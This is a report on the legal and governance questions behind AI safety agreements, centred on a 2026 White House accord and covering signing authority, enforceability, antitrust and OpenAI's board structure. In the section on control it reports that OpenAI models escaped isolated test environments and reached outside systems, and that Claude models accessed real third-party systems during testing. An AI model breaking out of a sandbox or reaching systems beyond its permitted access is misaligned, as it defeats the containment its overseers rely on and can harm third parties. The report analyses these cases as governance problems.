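# Who can commit AI developers to safety agreements, and how to check that signatories can carry them out

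## What is signed, and what has to happen afterwards

In artificial intelligence (AI) safety agreements, companies or governments publicly promise to limit the dangers of advanced AI systems. A company may promise to test a model before release, protect it from theft, let outsiders examine it, or hold it back if the risks turn out to be too high. Nearly all of these agreements date from 2023 or later, and most are voluntary.

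Chief executives, ministers and diplomats sign AI safety agreements, but other people and systems carry them out: researchers who run the tests, contractors, operators who build products on somebody else's model, and increasingly AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools and little supervision). An outsider who reads only the agreement can learn what a senior person was willing to sign, but not whether the organisation will act on it.

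In this report, the *signatory* is the company, body or state in whose name an agreement is made, and the signer is the person who signs it. A *developer* is a company that trains advanced general-purpose models, which the industry calls frontier models. *Authority to bind* is the legal power to create an obligation for an organisation or a state. It can be *actual authority*, which the organisation has given to the person acting for it, or *apparent authority*, which outsiders may reasonably assume from the way the organisation presents that person.

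### Three kinds of agreement

A company pledge is a promise developers make to the public, usually at a government's invitation and with no contract behind it. President Biden brokered the first large set in July and September 2023, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) by the law firm Crowell & Moring. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies went further and promised to publish *safety frameworks*, which are their policies on testing for severe risks and responding to any they find. Companies have kept both sets of pledges unevenly.

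Codes and standards go into more detail. A regulator, a standards body or an industry association writes them, and a company adopts them, often to show an authority or a customer that it meets some duty. For example, a developer that signs and follows the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI can cite it as evidence of compliance with the EU's AI Act. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, relayed a CNN report that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry organisation to test advanced models before deployment. The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which the American securities industry polices its own brokers.

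Governments also sign agreements with each other, either political declarations, which record shared intentions, or treaties, which create obligations. After a delegate signs a treaty, the state often still has to complete *ratification*, the formal act by which it accepts the treaty as binding. Developers sign neither, so a government that has promised something about frontier models still has to get companies to do it. Governments also disagree about whether to have common rules. At the United Nations in September 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, argued for a single set of global rules, while President Trump and Argentina's president, Javier Milei, opposed regulating in advance, according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026).

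A US presidential order of June 2026 falls between these categories. It lets the federal government vet the most advanced AI systems for national security risks for up to a month before their public release, but developers choose whether to take part (Newsday, 2026).

| Agreement | Date | In whose name | Main promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments | July and September 2023 | Fifteen companies | Test models before release, secure them, mark AI-made content |
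| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Cooperate on identifying the risks of frontier AI |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | December 2023 | Any organisation that adopts the standard | Run a documented management system for AI |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | Sixteen companies at first | Publish a safety framework; hold back models whose risks stay above set limits |
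| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI | Open for signature since September 2024 | States and the EU | Keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | July 2025 | Individual developers | Follow set steps on transparency, copyright and safety |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | September 2026 | Six companies | Four layers of controls and audits |

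### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, after a lunch with technology executives, President Donald Trump posted a one-page document on Truth Social. Its full title is "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general, and an executive order that day directed federal agencies to use the term.

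The text began with one of the companies it covers. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to a conversation Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had at a state dinner the week before. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reported that he spoke with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, and then circulated a draft before the lunch. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, gathered support among the guests. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the wording.

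Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the document. Each company should put in place four layers:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended (their "alignment"), during training and deployment. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
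2. An internal team with the power to make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the internal and external checkers and sees to it that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and accepted that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time". The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* compares the design to the way banks and public companies already manage risk, where management runs the controls and someone else tests them, so that management is not the only judge of its own work.

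Six executives signed alongside Trump: Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. All are chief executives except Brockman, who is OpenAI's president, according to the list in Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Musk's signature is more complicated because xAI is now part of SpaceX, according to Asianet Newsable's *Mag 7 Voices*. By December the White House was naming SpaceX among the companies that had signed.

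Several people attended the lunch but did not sign the Accord. Hindustan Times names Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir. Eastern Eye's *Why were Sundar Pichai, Jensen Huang, Greg Brockman and Satya Nadella* adds the heads of Palo Alto Networks and Broadcom. Microsoft's absence matters most for the promise made by OpenAI, which did sign. Microsoft is one of OpenAI's biggest commercial partners and a major supplier of its computing capacity, so a company with no commitments under the Accord owns some of the hardware behind OpenAI's models.

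Trump called the document "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". It contains no penalties, though a public promise can have some legal force without them. According to the National Law Review, it also lacks a federal agency to supervise compliance, qualifications for auditors, a standard of independence, a testing method, and any duty to publish the auditors' findings. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney quoted in MercoPress, objected that the companies get to "define what counts as safety".

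The wording is weak too. A former official of CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States for security risks, analyzes it in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The sentence introducing the four layers begins "we believe each company should", and "will" appears only in the promise to hold regular meetings. The former official writes that a government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" from a CFIUS agreement because nobody could ever show that a company had broken such a clause. Republic World writes that the document "mandates" the layers, which is stronger than the wording supports. The closing sentence is firmer, stating that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". That is a commitment of some kind, but it has no date or measure.

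On 3 December 2026, the six companies met the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force, which is chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The meeting produced some deadlines, which Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The companies only "will aim to" have the independent board committee meet by that same date to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

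As of 6 December, the pledges remained voluntary and the auditors had no deadline for finishing. The five milestones are a team, a contract, a plan, a set of standards and a meeting. A company could reach all of them before an outsider had assessed any of its controls. The order is also odd, since the auditor is due a month before the minimum standards that an audit would presumably use.

### Five conditions for relying on a signature

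Suppose that a regulator, or a rival company deciding whether to match a promise, wants to know how far to rely on a document like this. A signature gives good reason to expect performance only if:

1. the signer could bind the signatory;
2. whoever has the final say will not reverse the promise;
3. those who do the work will follow it;
4. the signatory has the means to carry it out;
5. outsiders can tell whether it has done so.

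The argument concerns what the signature adds. A company might do everything in the Accord because it meant to anyway, and Crowell & Moring point out that many developers already have internal safety teams. An outsider who expects those teams to keep working is relying on the company's existing habits, and would have had the same reason to expect this on 28 September.

Conditions one to four all have to hold for a company to keep its promise. If an observer gives each an 80% chance of holding and treats them as independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. In real companies the conditions are not independent, since a determined chief executive with a large budget may secure several at once. But the calculation shows how a promise can look fairly solid on each condition and still be more likely than not to fail on at least one. Condition five is different because a company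 can keep a promise without outsiders being able to tell, but it then loses little if it quietly stops.

Each condition can be tested against a line in the Accord. The line for authority is the last one, "each of our companies are committed to doing this", which describes a commitment by companies but was signed by six individuals. Whether a president of OpenAI could bind the company depends on the powers it gave that office or led others to believe the office had. Musk's signature also raises the question of which company it commits.

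The *final say* is the right to make, block or reverse a decision when others in the organisation disagree. Under the Accord, an "independent committee of the board of directors" oversees the checkers and makes sure that the company deals with problems. But The National Law Review observes that the text doesn't specify what the committee must do when an auditor finds something serious. If a chief executive wants to launch a model and the committee has an alarming report about it, the one-page text doesn't establish which of them has the final say.

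*Control* is the practical ability to make the people and systems that do the work act as promised. The companies are to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which means controlling software. Business Standard's *US AI accord* recounts that OpenAI's models escaped isolated environments during cybersecurity evaluations, gained internet access and accessed external systems, and that Anthropic reported several cases of its Claude models reaching real third-party systems in testing. The researchers had not intended any of this. Contractors and customers pose a more ordinary version of the same problem, and the usual remedy is a *flow-down clause*, a contract term that passes an obligation on to them, which the Accord does not call for.

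*Capacity to implement* means having the money, staff, knowledge, technology and access that a promise requires. The Accord's first layer has companies "monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models during training and deployment". These six companies can afford the staff. It is less certain that they have the knowledge, because AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* takes up this problem. A company can promise in good faith to monitor a property that nobody yet measures well, and hiring an auditor does not solve this if the auditor relies on the same poor methods.

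The last step is *verification*, which means gathering evidence, outside the signatory's sole control, that it can do or has done what it promised. The relevant line is the one on "independent assessments of whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". Under the Accord, the company picks the auditor and may keep the report to itself, so the public might know only that an audit happened and that the company was satisfied with it.

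American law already applies a stricter test to agreements with CFIUS to reduce a security risk. These must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable, as the former official explains in Homeland Security News Wire. "Verifiable" and "monitorable" correspond to the last of the five conditions. None of the five covers "effective", which concerns whether keeping the promise would reduce the danger. Weatherall's objection is about effectiveness, since a signatory could satisfy all five conditions while reliably and openly meeting a safety standard that it had set too low.

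### One promise, four ways to fail

Authority, control, capacity and compliance are easy to confuse because their failures can look the same from outside. Suppose a developer promises to give an outside laboratory two weeks with every new model before release.

*The signatory lacks authority.* The head of public policy signed the promise, but company rules reserve such commitments for the board, which never approved this one. The laboratory knew about the rule. The engineers may still hand over the next model out of goodwill, but if they stop, the laboratory cannot hold the company to the promise.

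*Control fails.* The board approved the promise and the chief executive means to keep it. But an AI agent that manages software releases makes the model available to customers on the fifth day, because nobody included the two-week wait in its instructions.

A company may lack the capacity to keep its promise even when everyone there is willing and the release process is sound. For example, it may have promised outsiders access to a model but have no secure way to let them run one that large, and building one may take until spring. Delaying the launch would not by itself provide the promised access.

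*Compliance fails.* *Compliance* means doing what the agreement requires. The board has approved, the staff and the agents follow instructions, and the secure access works. On the third day a competitor launches, and the chief executive orders an immediate release, choosing to break an agreement the company could have kept.

The four failures need different remedies. A board resolution fixes only the first. The second requires better management and better-designed systems, and the third requires money and time. A penalty makes most sense for the fourth, where somebody weighed the promise against a commercial gain. Fining a company that lacks the technical means may only lead it to promise less.

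The same puzzle could arise at the Accord's first deadline. If one of the six has no external auditor on 1 January 2027, the reason could be that its board never adopted the Accord, its purchasing department stalled, no qualified firm was available, or its leaders changed their minds. The Accord does not assign any agency to find out which.

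## Legal power to bind a company

Company law determines whether the Accord needed any board's approval. In the United States, this is mostly state law, and Delaware's matters most because many large American companies, including several AI developers, are incorporated there.

### From signature to obligation

Under section 141(a) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, the board of directors manages a company's business or directs the people who do. The company's charter, the founding document it files with the state, can change this arrangement. Directors hold this power as a group. They normally decide by majority vote at a meeting, or by unanimous written consent without one, so one director cannot commit the company just by being a director.

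Boards cannot approve every purchase, so they delegate. A company's bylaws (its internal rules) or a board resolution sets out what each officer may do. The Delaware Code does not list what a chief executive can sign. That authority comes from the board, and under section 122(5) any delegation to an officer stays subject to the board's power to manage the company.

Agency law determines when one person's acts bind another. American courts often follow the American Law Institute's summary of it, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006). An officer has actual authority if the company's words or conduct give the officer good reason to believe that it wants the act done. A resolution can grant this authority expressly, or the authority can come with the job. For example, a head of security who regularly buys testing services can sign another testing contract.

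Apparent authority depends on an outsider's reasonable belief, which has to come from something the company did, so nobody can create it merely by claiming to have it. OpenAI gave Greg Brockman the title of president, and in December it took part in the follow-up meeting on the Accord he had signed. A court would probably find that he had at least apparent authority to sign a statement of that kind.

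A more demanding document could change the answer. In *Lee v. Jenkins Brothers* (1959), a federal appeals court stated the usual rule that a president can bind a company in the ordinary course of business but not to "extraordinary" contracts. A promise to run certain tests before each launch looks ordinary for a developer that already tests its models, but a promise to stop training for six months or to give an outside body a veto over launches does not. An outsider has more reason to ask whether the board agreed when a promise costs more, lasts longer or gives away more of the board's own judgement. Someone who had reason to doubt the signer's authority and didn't ask cannot easily argue later that the signer appeared to have it. Banks ask for a copy of the board's resolution before they lend, and a laboratory or a government could do the same.

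A deal made without the required approval can still bind the company if the company approves it afterwards, either openly or by behaving as if the deal were its own. Section 124 mostly prevents a company from escaping a deal by arguing that it lacked the corporate power to make it, although a stockholder may still ask a court to stop an act that goes beyond the company's powers.

A chief executive acting only in that role cannot set up the Accord's fourth layer, the independent board committee, because section 141(c) has the board designate its own committees. The promise that companies "will aim to" have the committee meet by the end of January is consistent with that limit, though the limit may not be the reason for the wording.

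### What kind of promise was it?

A signer can have full authority and still create no enforceable duty. A contract generally requires an exchange, in which each side gives or promises something, and an intention to be bound. The Accord shows little sign of either. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson called the Accord a statement of principles and voluntary commitments by the industry. Courts sometimes enforce a one-sided promise when someone reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result, but a member of the public would struggle to show such reliance on a one-page pledge.

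Companies can put the same safety promise into several legal forms:

| Instrument | Who can create it | Who can enforce it | Who can cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | An authorised officer, or the board for unusual deals | The other party, in court | Both parties together, or one of them if the terms allow |
| Charter provision | The board and the stockholders | Mainly stockholders | The board and the stockholders, by amending the charter |
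| Published policy, such as a safety framework | Management or the board | Nobody directly; consumer protection authorities if it misleads | The company, at any time |
| Public pledge | An officer who speaks for the company | Nobody directly; consumer protection authorities if it misleads | The company, at any time |
| Signed code, such as the EU's | A signer with authority to bind the company | The regulator, through the law behind the code | The signatory, at any time, though the law still applies |
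| Statutory filing | The company, because a law requires it | The authority that the law names | The company can update it, but only lawmakers can end the duty |

Whether a commitment is legally enforceable depends more on the form of the document than on the seniority of the signer. A mid-level manager with authority to sign a testing contract can give a laboratory rights it can enforce in court, while a chief executive who signs a pledge at the White House may create no enforceable rights. Legislation can also turn a voluntary policy into a legal duty, as some state AI laws now do by requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks.

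If a developer breaks a contract, a court will usually award the other party money for its loss, but a laboratory denied access to a model for two weeks may have lost very little money. The public, which the promise was meant to protect, is normally not a party to the contract and cannot sue. The parties can reduce these problems by agreeing in advance on a payment for each breach, or by naming someone else who may enforce the contract.

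### When breaking a pledge is deceptive

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, applies this prohibition to the first White House pledges, of July 2023. Those pledges had no enforcement terms, but the companies made them publicly, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had already treated broken public promises as deceptive in other industries.

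Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what people choose. The FTC would have a strong case against a developer that advertised to hospitals that an outside laboratory tests every model before release, but had quietly stopped sending models to the laboratory. A case based on the Accord would be much weaker, because most of the Accord's text describes what the companies "believe" they "should" do, and the FTC would have to show that the pledge mattered to somebody choosing a chatbot.

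A company can also abandon a pledge without deceiving anyone. A promise is deceptive if the company never meant to keep it, or if the company leaves it posted after it has stopped complying. A developer that announces on Monday that it is dropping a testing pledge, and launches the untested model on Tuesday, has broken its word but has probably not misled anyone who buys on Wednesday. Section 5 therefore gives companies much more reason to disclose that they are abandoning a pledge than to keep it.

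The remedy is weak as well. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement of this sort. It usually obtains an order, often lasting twenty years, to stop misleading people. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that the agency could not use its main route into federal court to recover money for consumers. The agency can still seek money through a slower route if a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Companies tend to face serious penalties only when they violate an earlier order. Facebook accepted an order over its privacy promises in 2012 and agreed to pay $5 billion for violating it in 2019. An order can require a compliance programme, but a company may also be able to comply with an order by deleting the promise.

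Individuals cannot sue under section 5, so they use state law. In November 2026 a federal magistrate judge in California let customers pursue Anthropic over advertisements for "5x or 20x more usage" on its Max subscriptions, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Must Face Lawsuit Over Claude Subscription Marketing*. The surviving claims were for deceptive advertising, negligent misrepresentation and breach of contract. The judge found the customers' reading plausible enough for the case to continue, but has not decided whether the advertisements misled anyone. The complaint involved a specific number, a price and customers who had paid it, which complaints about safety pledges usually lack.

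### Signing and leaving the EU code

A company joins the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI by sending in a form. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission asks for a signer with "sufficient authority to bind the provider", such as a senior executive. In EU law, the provider is the company that places a model on the market. The Commission's standard is close to ordinary agency law, since outsiders would expect a senior executive to have that power.

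A company that signs the GPAI Code of Practice makes a limited commitment. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes signing as a way for providers to "signal their intent to adhere". A signatory may withdraw at any time. If the text changes, the Commission invites signatories to sign again, so a signature covers only the version signed.

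A company that leaves the code is still bound by the AI Act. It must show compliance in some other way and report its measures to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body for these models. The Commission expects it to explain how those measures meet the Act, for example by comparing them with the code point by point. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to test its models. A company that opts out of one chapter loses the code's benefits for that chapter. Withdrawal carries no formal penalty, but it brings more paperwork and scrutiny than abandoning a White House pledge.

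### Subsidiaries, mergers and future boards

When a chief executive signs an ordinary contract for a single company, it is fairly safe to assume that the company is bound. That assumption is less reliable when more than one company or board is involved.

Each company in a group is a separate legal person, even when one owns all of another. A parent's signature therefore commits only the parent, though the parent can choose its subsidiary's directors and press them to comply. A subsidiary's signature likewise doesn't commit its parent. Sundar Pichai signed the Accord for Google, a subsidiary of Alphabet, so on a literal reading Alphabet made no promise. Careful drafters have both companies sign, or have the parent promise to make its subsidiaries comply. The parent can also guarantee the subsidiary's performance, which section 122(13) of the Delaware Code expressly allows when the parent wholly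 owns the subsidiary.

Elon Musk's signature for xAI, now part of SpaceX, is an example of this problem. It is unclear which legal entity made the promise, though nobody doubts that Musk can speak for either company.

If xAI still exists as a subsidiary, its promises stay with it, and SpaceX is committed only to what SpaceX has separately accepted. If xAI has merged into another company, the surviving company normally takes over its debts and contracts automatically. A voluntary pledge is neither a debt nor a contract, so it may not transfer, and the new owner could treat it as a former company's policy. SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024, so Texas law now governs its board. The same question about who is committed arises in Europe, where xAI signed the safety and security chapter of the EU code in 2025. If another company in the group now provides the models there,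 it could remove the doubt by signing a new form in its own name.

Binding future boards is harder still, because directors elected next year have the same power to manage the company as the directors who made the promise. The leading recent case concerns the investment bank Moelis & Company. The day before its shares began trading in 2014, the company agreed that its board would get written consent from its founder, Ken Moelis, before taking any of eighteen kinds of action. The agreement also secured him a majority of board seats and a proportionate share of the seats on every committee. A pension fund that owned shares in the company sued.

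In *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, the trial judge, Laster (2024), struck down most of the terms of the founder's agreement. He used a test from 1956, under which an arrangement outside the charter fails if it takes away, "in a very substantial way", the directors' duty to use their own best judgement. The company argued that every contract limits a board. For example, an exclusive supply contract stops it from buying elsewhere, and a loan agreement may penalise it for paying dividends. Laster agreed but distinguished commercial contracts from agreements about who governs the company. The founder's agreement had no commercial transaction behind it and no end date, the board could not terminate it, and nearly all its terms were aimed at the board. He added that the founder could have obtained most of what he wanted through the charter.

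Delaware's legislature responded with section 122(18), in force since 1 August 2024 (Mondaq, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis*). It lets a company promise current or prospective stockholders not to take specified actions, or to get someone's consent before taking them. The company must receive something in return, and the terms must not conflict with its charter or include anything that state law would forbid in a charter.

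Then, on 20 January 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's decision because the pension fund had sued too late. The court did not rule on whether the terms were valid, according to Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026). The delay mattered because the law treats void and voidable acts differently, as *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund* (O'Connell and Lagoumis, 2026) explains. A void act has no legal effect, so nobody can approve it later and a challenge is never too late. A voidable act stands unless somebody challenges it in time. The court held that the founder's terms were at most voidable, since the company could lawfully have achieved the same result by amending its charter. The fund's claims dated from 2014, and the comparable time limit was three years, as Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses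 Controversial Moelis Decision* notes.

Whether a safety promise is valid depends on who receives it and how much it covers. An ordinary contract that gives a testing laboratory two weeks with each new model resembles a supply agreement and should be valid. A deal requiring an outside safety council's consent to every major decision looks much more like the founder's agreement. Section 122(18) would help if the promise went to an investor. For example, someone buying shares in a developer could require it to release no model above a certain capability without an independent evaluator's consent. The section does not cover a promise to a ministry, a rival or the public, unless the recipient is also buying shares. A company that wants such a promise to outlast its present directors would do better to put it in the charter, because stockholders have to vote on any change to it.

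Directors must also be able to justify the promise to stockholders, to whom they owe duties of loyalty and care. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), a report by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, concluded that Delaware law would probably permit even an unusually expensive promise, a commitment by AI developers to donate part of any extraordinarily large future profits. Under the business judgement rule, courts generally defer to directors who act loyally and carefully. Courts have also long tolerated corporate gifts of reasonable size that could plausibly benefit the company, for instance through goodwill. Section 122(9) expressly empowers companies to make donations for the public welfare.

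The reasoning carries over fairly well to safety promises. A board can say that testing prevents lawsuits, reassures customers and keeps regulators friendly. That argument weakens as the cost rises, and a long pause while competitors carry on could cost a developer far more than a gift would. The rule also protects directors who choose to make a promise, and it equally protects later directors who decide, carefully and loyally, to drop one that the company is free to cancel.

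### Agreements that rivals may not lawfully make

Board approval does not make an illegal agreement legal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, which could include a deal between competing developers to slow AI development.

Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes two ways a court might treat a pacing agreement. If the court saw a "naked" restriction of output, whose only purpose was to limit production, it would find the agreement illegal without examining its effects, and a safety motive would be unlikely to save it. If the restriction were part of a legitimate collaboration, the court would apply the rule of reason and weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. Drafting could decide which test applies. A promise by several companies to slow down together is more likely to be treated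 as a naked restriction, while an agreement to fund safety research jointly, with each company setting its own timetable, is much easier to defend.

The question became urgent on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling on the industry to pace its development. Part of the plan needs no agreement among rivals. Anthropic committed on its own to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would do the same. But the plan also calls for developers to coordinate on common limits, which could cover the computing power used in training, the design of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would be legally difficult and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

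Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said much the same about the company's ongoing safety talks with Anthropic and Google. Altman's and Amodei's positions conflict less than they seem to. Companies can probably share information about a dangerous flaw without an exemption, but Amodei proposed agreeing on limits to training, and Altman's reply does not show that this would be lawful.

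Subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September. They allege that Amodei's essay and the approving replies that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis posted the same day were part of an illegal agreement that reduced the value of their subscriptions. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), they also cite a July statement in which senior staff at several developers said that no company could slow down alone. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for rules or an exemption.

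The plaintiffs have a difficult case to prove. Section 1 requires an agreement, and the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough to suggest one. Public messages of support are stronger evidence of an agreement than similar behaviour, but much weaker evidence than a schedule or a cap. The plaintiffs must also show that a slowdown harmed them. Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, reported on 16 November that the judge had refused SpaceXAI's request to be separated from the case. That ruling did not decide whether the companies agreed to anything unlawful.

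Officials have shown little enthusiasm for a waiver. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said that requests for both regulation and an antitrust exemption set off "all of my alarm bells", because together they could protect the leading companies from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any developer with a specific concern, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Woodward also pointed to a 2014 policy statement that allows companies to share technical information about cyber threats. The statement is a good template for reporting an AI model's vulnerabilities, but it doesn't cover release dates or the pace of development.

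The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to a panel of antitrust experts. Its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed a formal exemption and many welcomed guidance from the agencies. One said that industries have long used safety as cover for standards that hurt competition. Another doubted that agencies could lawfully weigh safety against lost competition, citing a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding endangered the public. A third favored regulation in advance instead, arguing that the developers had shown they lacked the incentive to protect the public themselves. Only one of the seven answers the Chamber quotes left room for an exemption. The panel is small and the Chamber assembled it, so the answers are better evidence of how some specialists reason than of what the profession as a whole believes.

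Guidance would also give only partial protection. An agency can say what it will not prosecute, and judges may find its view persuasive, but it cannot create an exemption that Congress has not passed or stop private plaintiffs like the subscribers from suing. The waiver that Amodei asked the government to issue would therefore need an act of Congress to give full protection. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, issued in 2000, without replacing them and are now consulting on new ones, according to CEI, a free-market advocacy group that wants the new version to cover AI safety.

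Under the Accord, each company can build its own controls and hire its own auditor without consulting a rival. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and those meetings carry more legal risk if the discussion moves from how to test a model to when to release one. The president's signature on the Accord gives the companies no legal exemption.

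## Who has the final say inside an AI company

Developers can lawfully cancel most of their safety promises, so an outsider needs to know who inside the company could cancel them. Often someone other than the signatory can. Greg Brockman signed the Accord for OpenAI, but he works under Sam Altman, the directors can dismiss Altman, and a separate foundation chooses the directors. Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, signed for Meta and has nobody above him.

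| Signatory | Who signed | Who chooses the directors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Greg Brockman, president | The OpenAI Foundation chooses all of them |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, chief executive | A trust elects four of seven; the co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes for the rest |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive | Zuckerberg, through shares with extra votes |
| Google | Sundar Pichai, chief executive | Its parent Alphabet, where two founders hold just over half the votes |
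| xAI | Elon Musk | SpaceX, which Musk controls |
| Nvidia | Jensen Huang, chief executive | Shareholders, with one vote per share |

The last column lists legal rights. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors used theirs, and lost.

### The OpenAI board against its staff

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose directors chose their own successors. Donations could not pay for its plans, so in 2019 it moved its business into a for-profit company that could take money from Microsoft and other investors. The nonprofit's directors kept full control. OpenAI told investors to think of their investments "in the spirit of a donation".

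On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors (Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley) dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and director, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, resigned in protest. Microsoft, which owned 49% of the for-profit company, got a few minutes' notice of the dismissal. This account comes from *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, by the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026).

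No investor had the right to reverse the decision, but over the weekend Microsoft, the investment firm Thrive Capital and OpenAI's own managers pressed the board to take Altman back. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die. One of them answered that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". On Sunday the board appointed a new interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, to replace Mira Murati, whom it had appointed two days earlier. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would join it to lead a new research team.

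On Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying that they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati signed it, and so did Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman three days earlier. By 22 November the board had given in and reinstated Altman as chief executive. D'Angelo was the only one of the four to keep a seat, and Microsoft had won the right to send an observer to board meetings.

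The directors kept their legal powers throughout and could still appoint whomever they liked, but that person would have had almost no staff. Microsoft's offer mattered because it let employees threaten to leave without risking their careers. Many also had money at stake, since Thrive had been preparing to buy employees' shares at a reported company valuation of about $86 billion.

A board's power to block a model's release is less fragile than its power to dismiss a popular chief executive. Blocking a release only requires employees to wait, while a dismissal requires hundreds of them to keep working under someone else.

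### OpenAI after its 2025 reorganisation

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have left its nonprofit as a large shareholder without control. It dropped the plan after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise the nonprofit. Under the structure the attorneys general accepted in October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and owns 26% of OpenAI Group. The Group is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects.

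The Foundation appoints every director of the Group despite holding a minority stake. Holders of two-thirds of the other shares can remove up to a third of the directors in any twelve months, but they gain little by doing so because the Foundation picks the replacements. Under the Group's charter, directors "must solely consider the Mission" on safety and security, so they cannot weigh profits in those decisions.

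The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand changes to a model or halt its release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The Accord contains no power this strong. But as of spring 2026, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the Group's board, including Altman, so nearly the same people made the board's decisions and checked them. The attorneys general reduced the problem by requiring the committee's chair to stay off the Group's board. They can also intervene if the committee neglects its work, although Fried and Reiter doubt that the attorneys general have the means or the political strength to intervene well.

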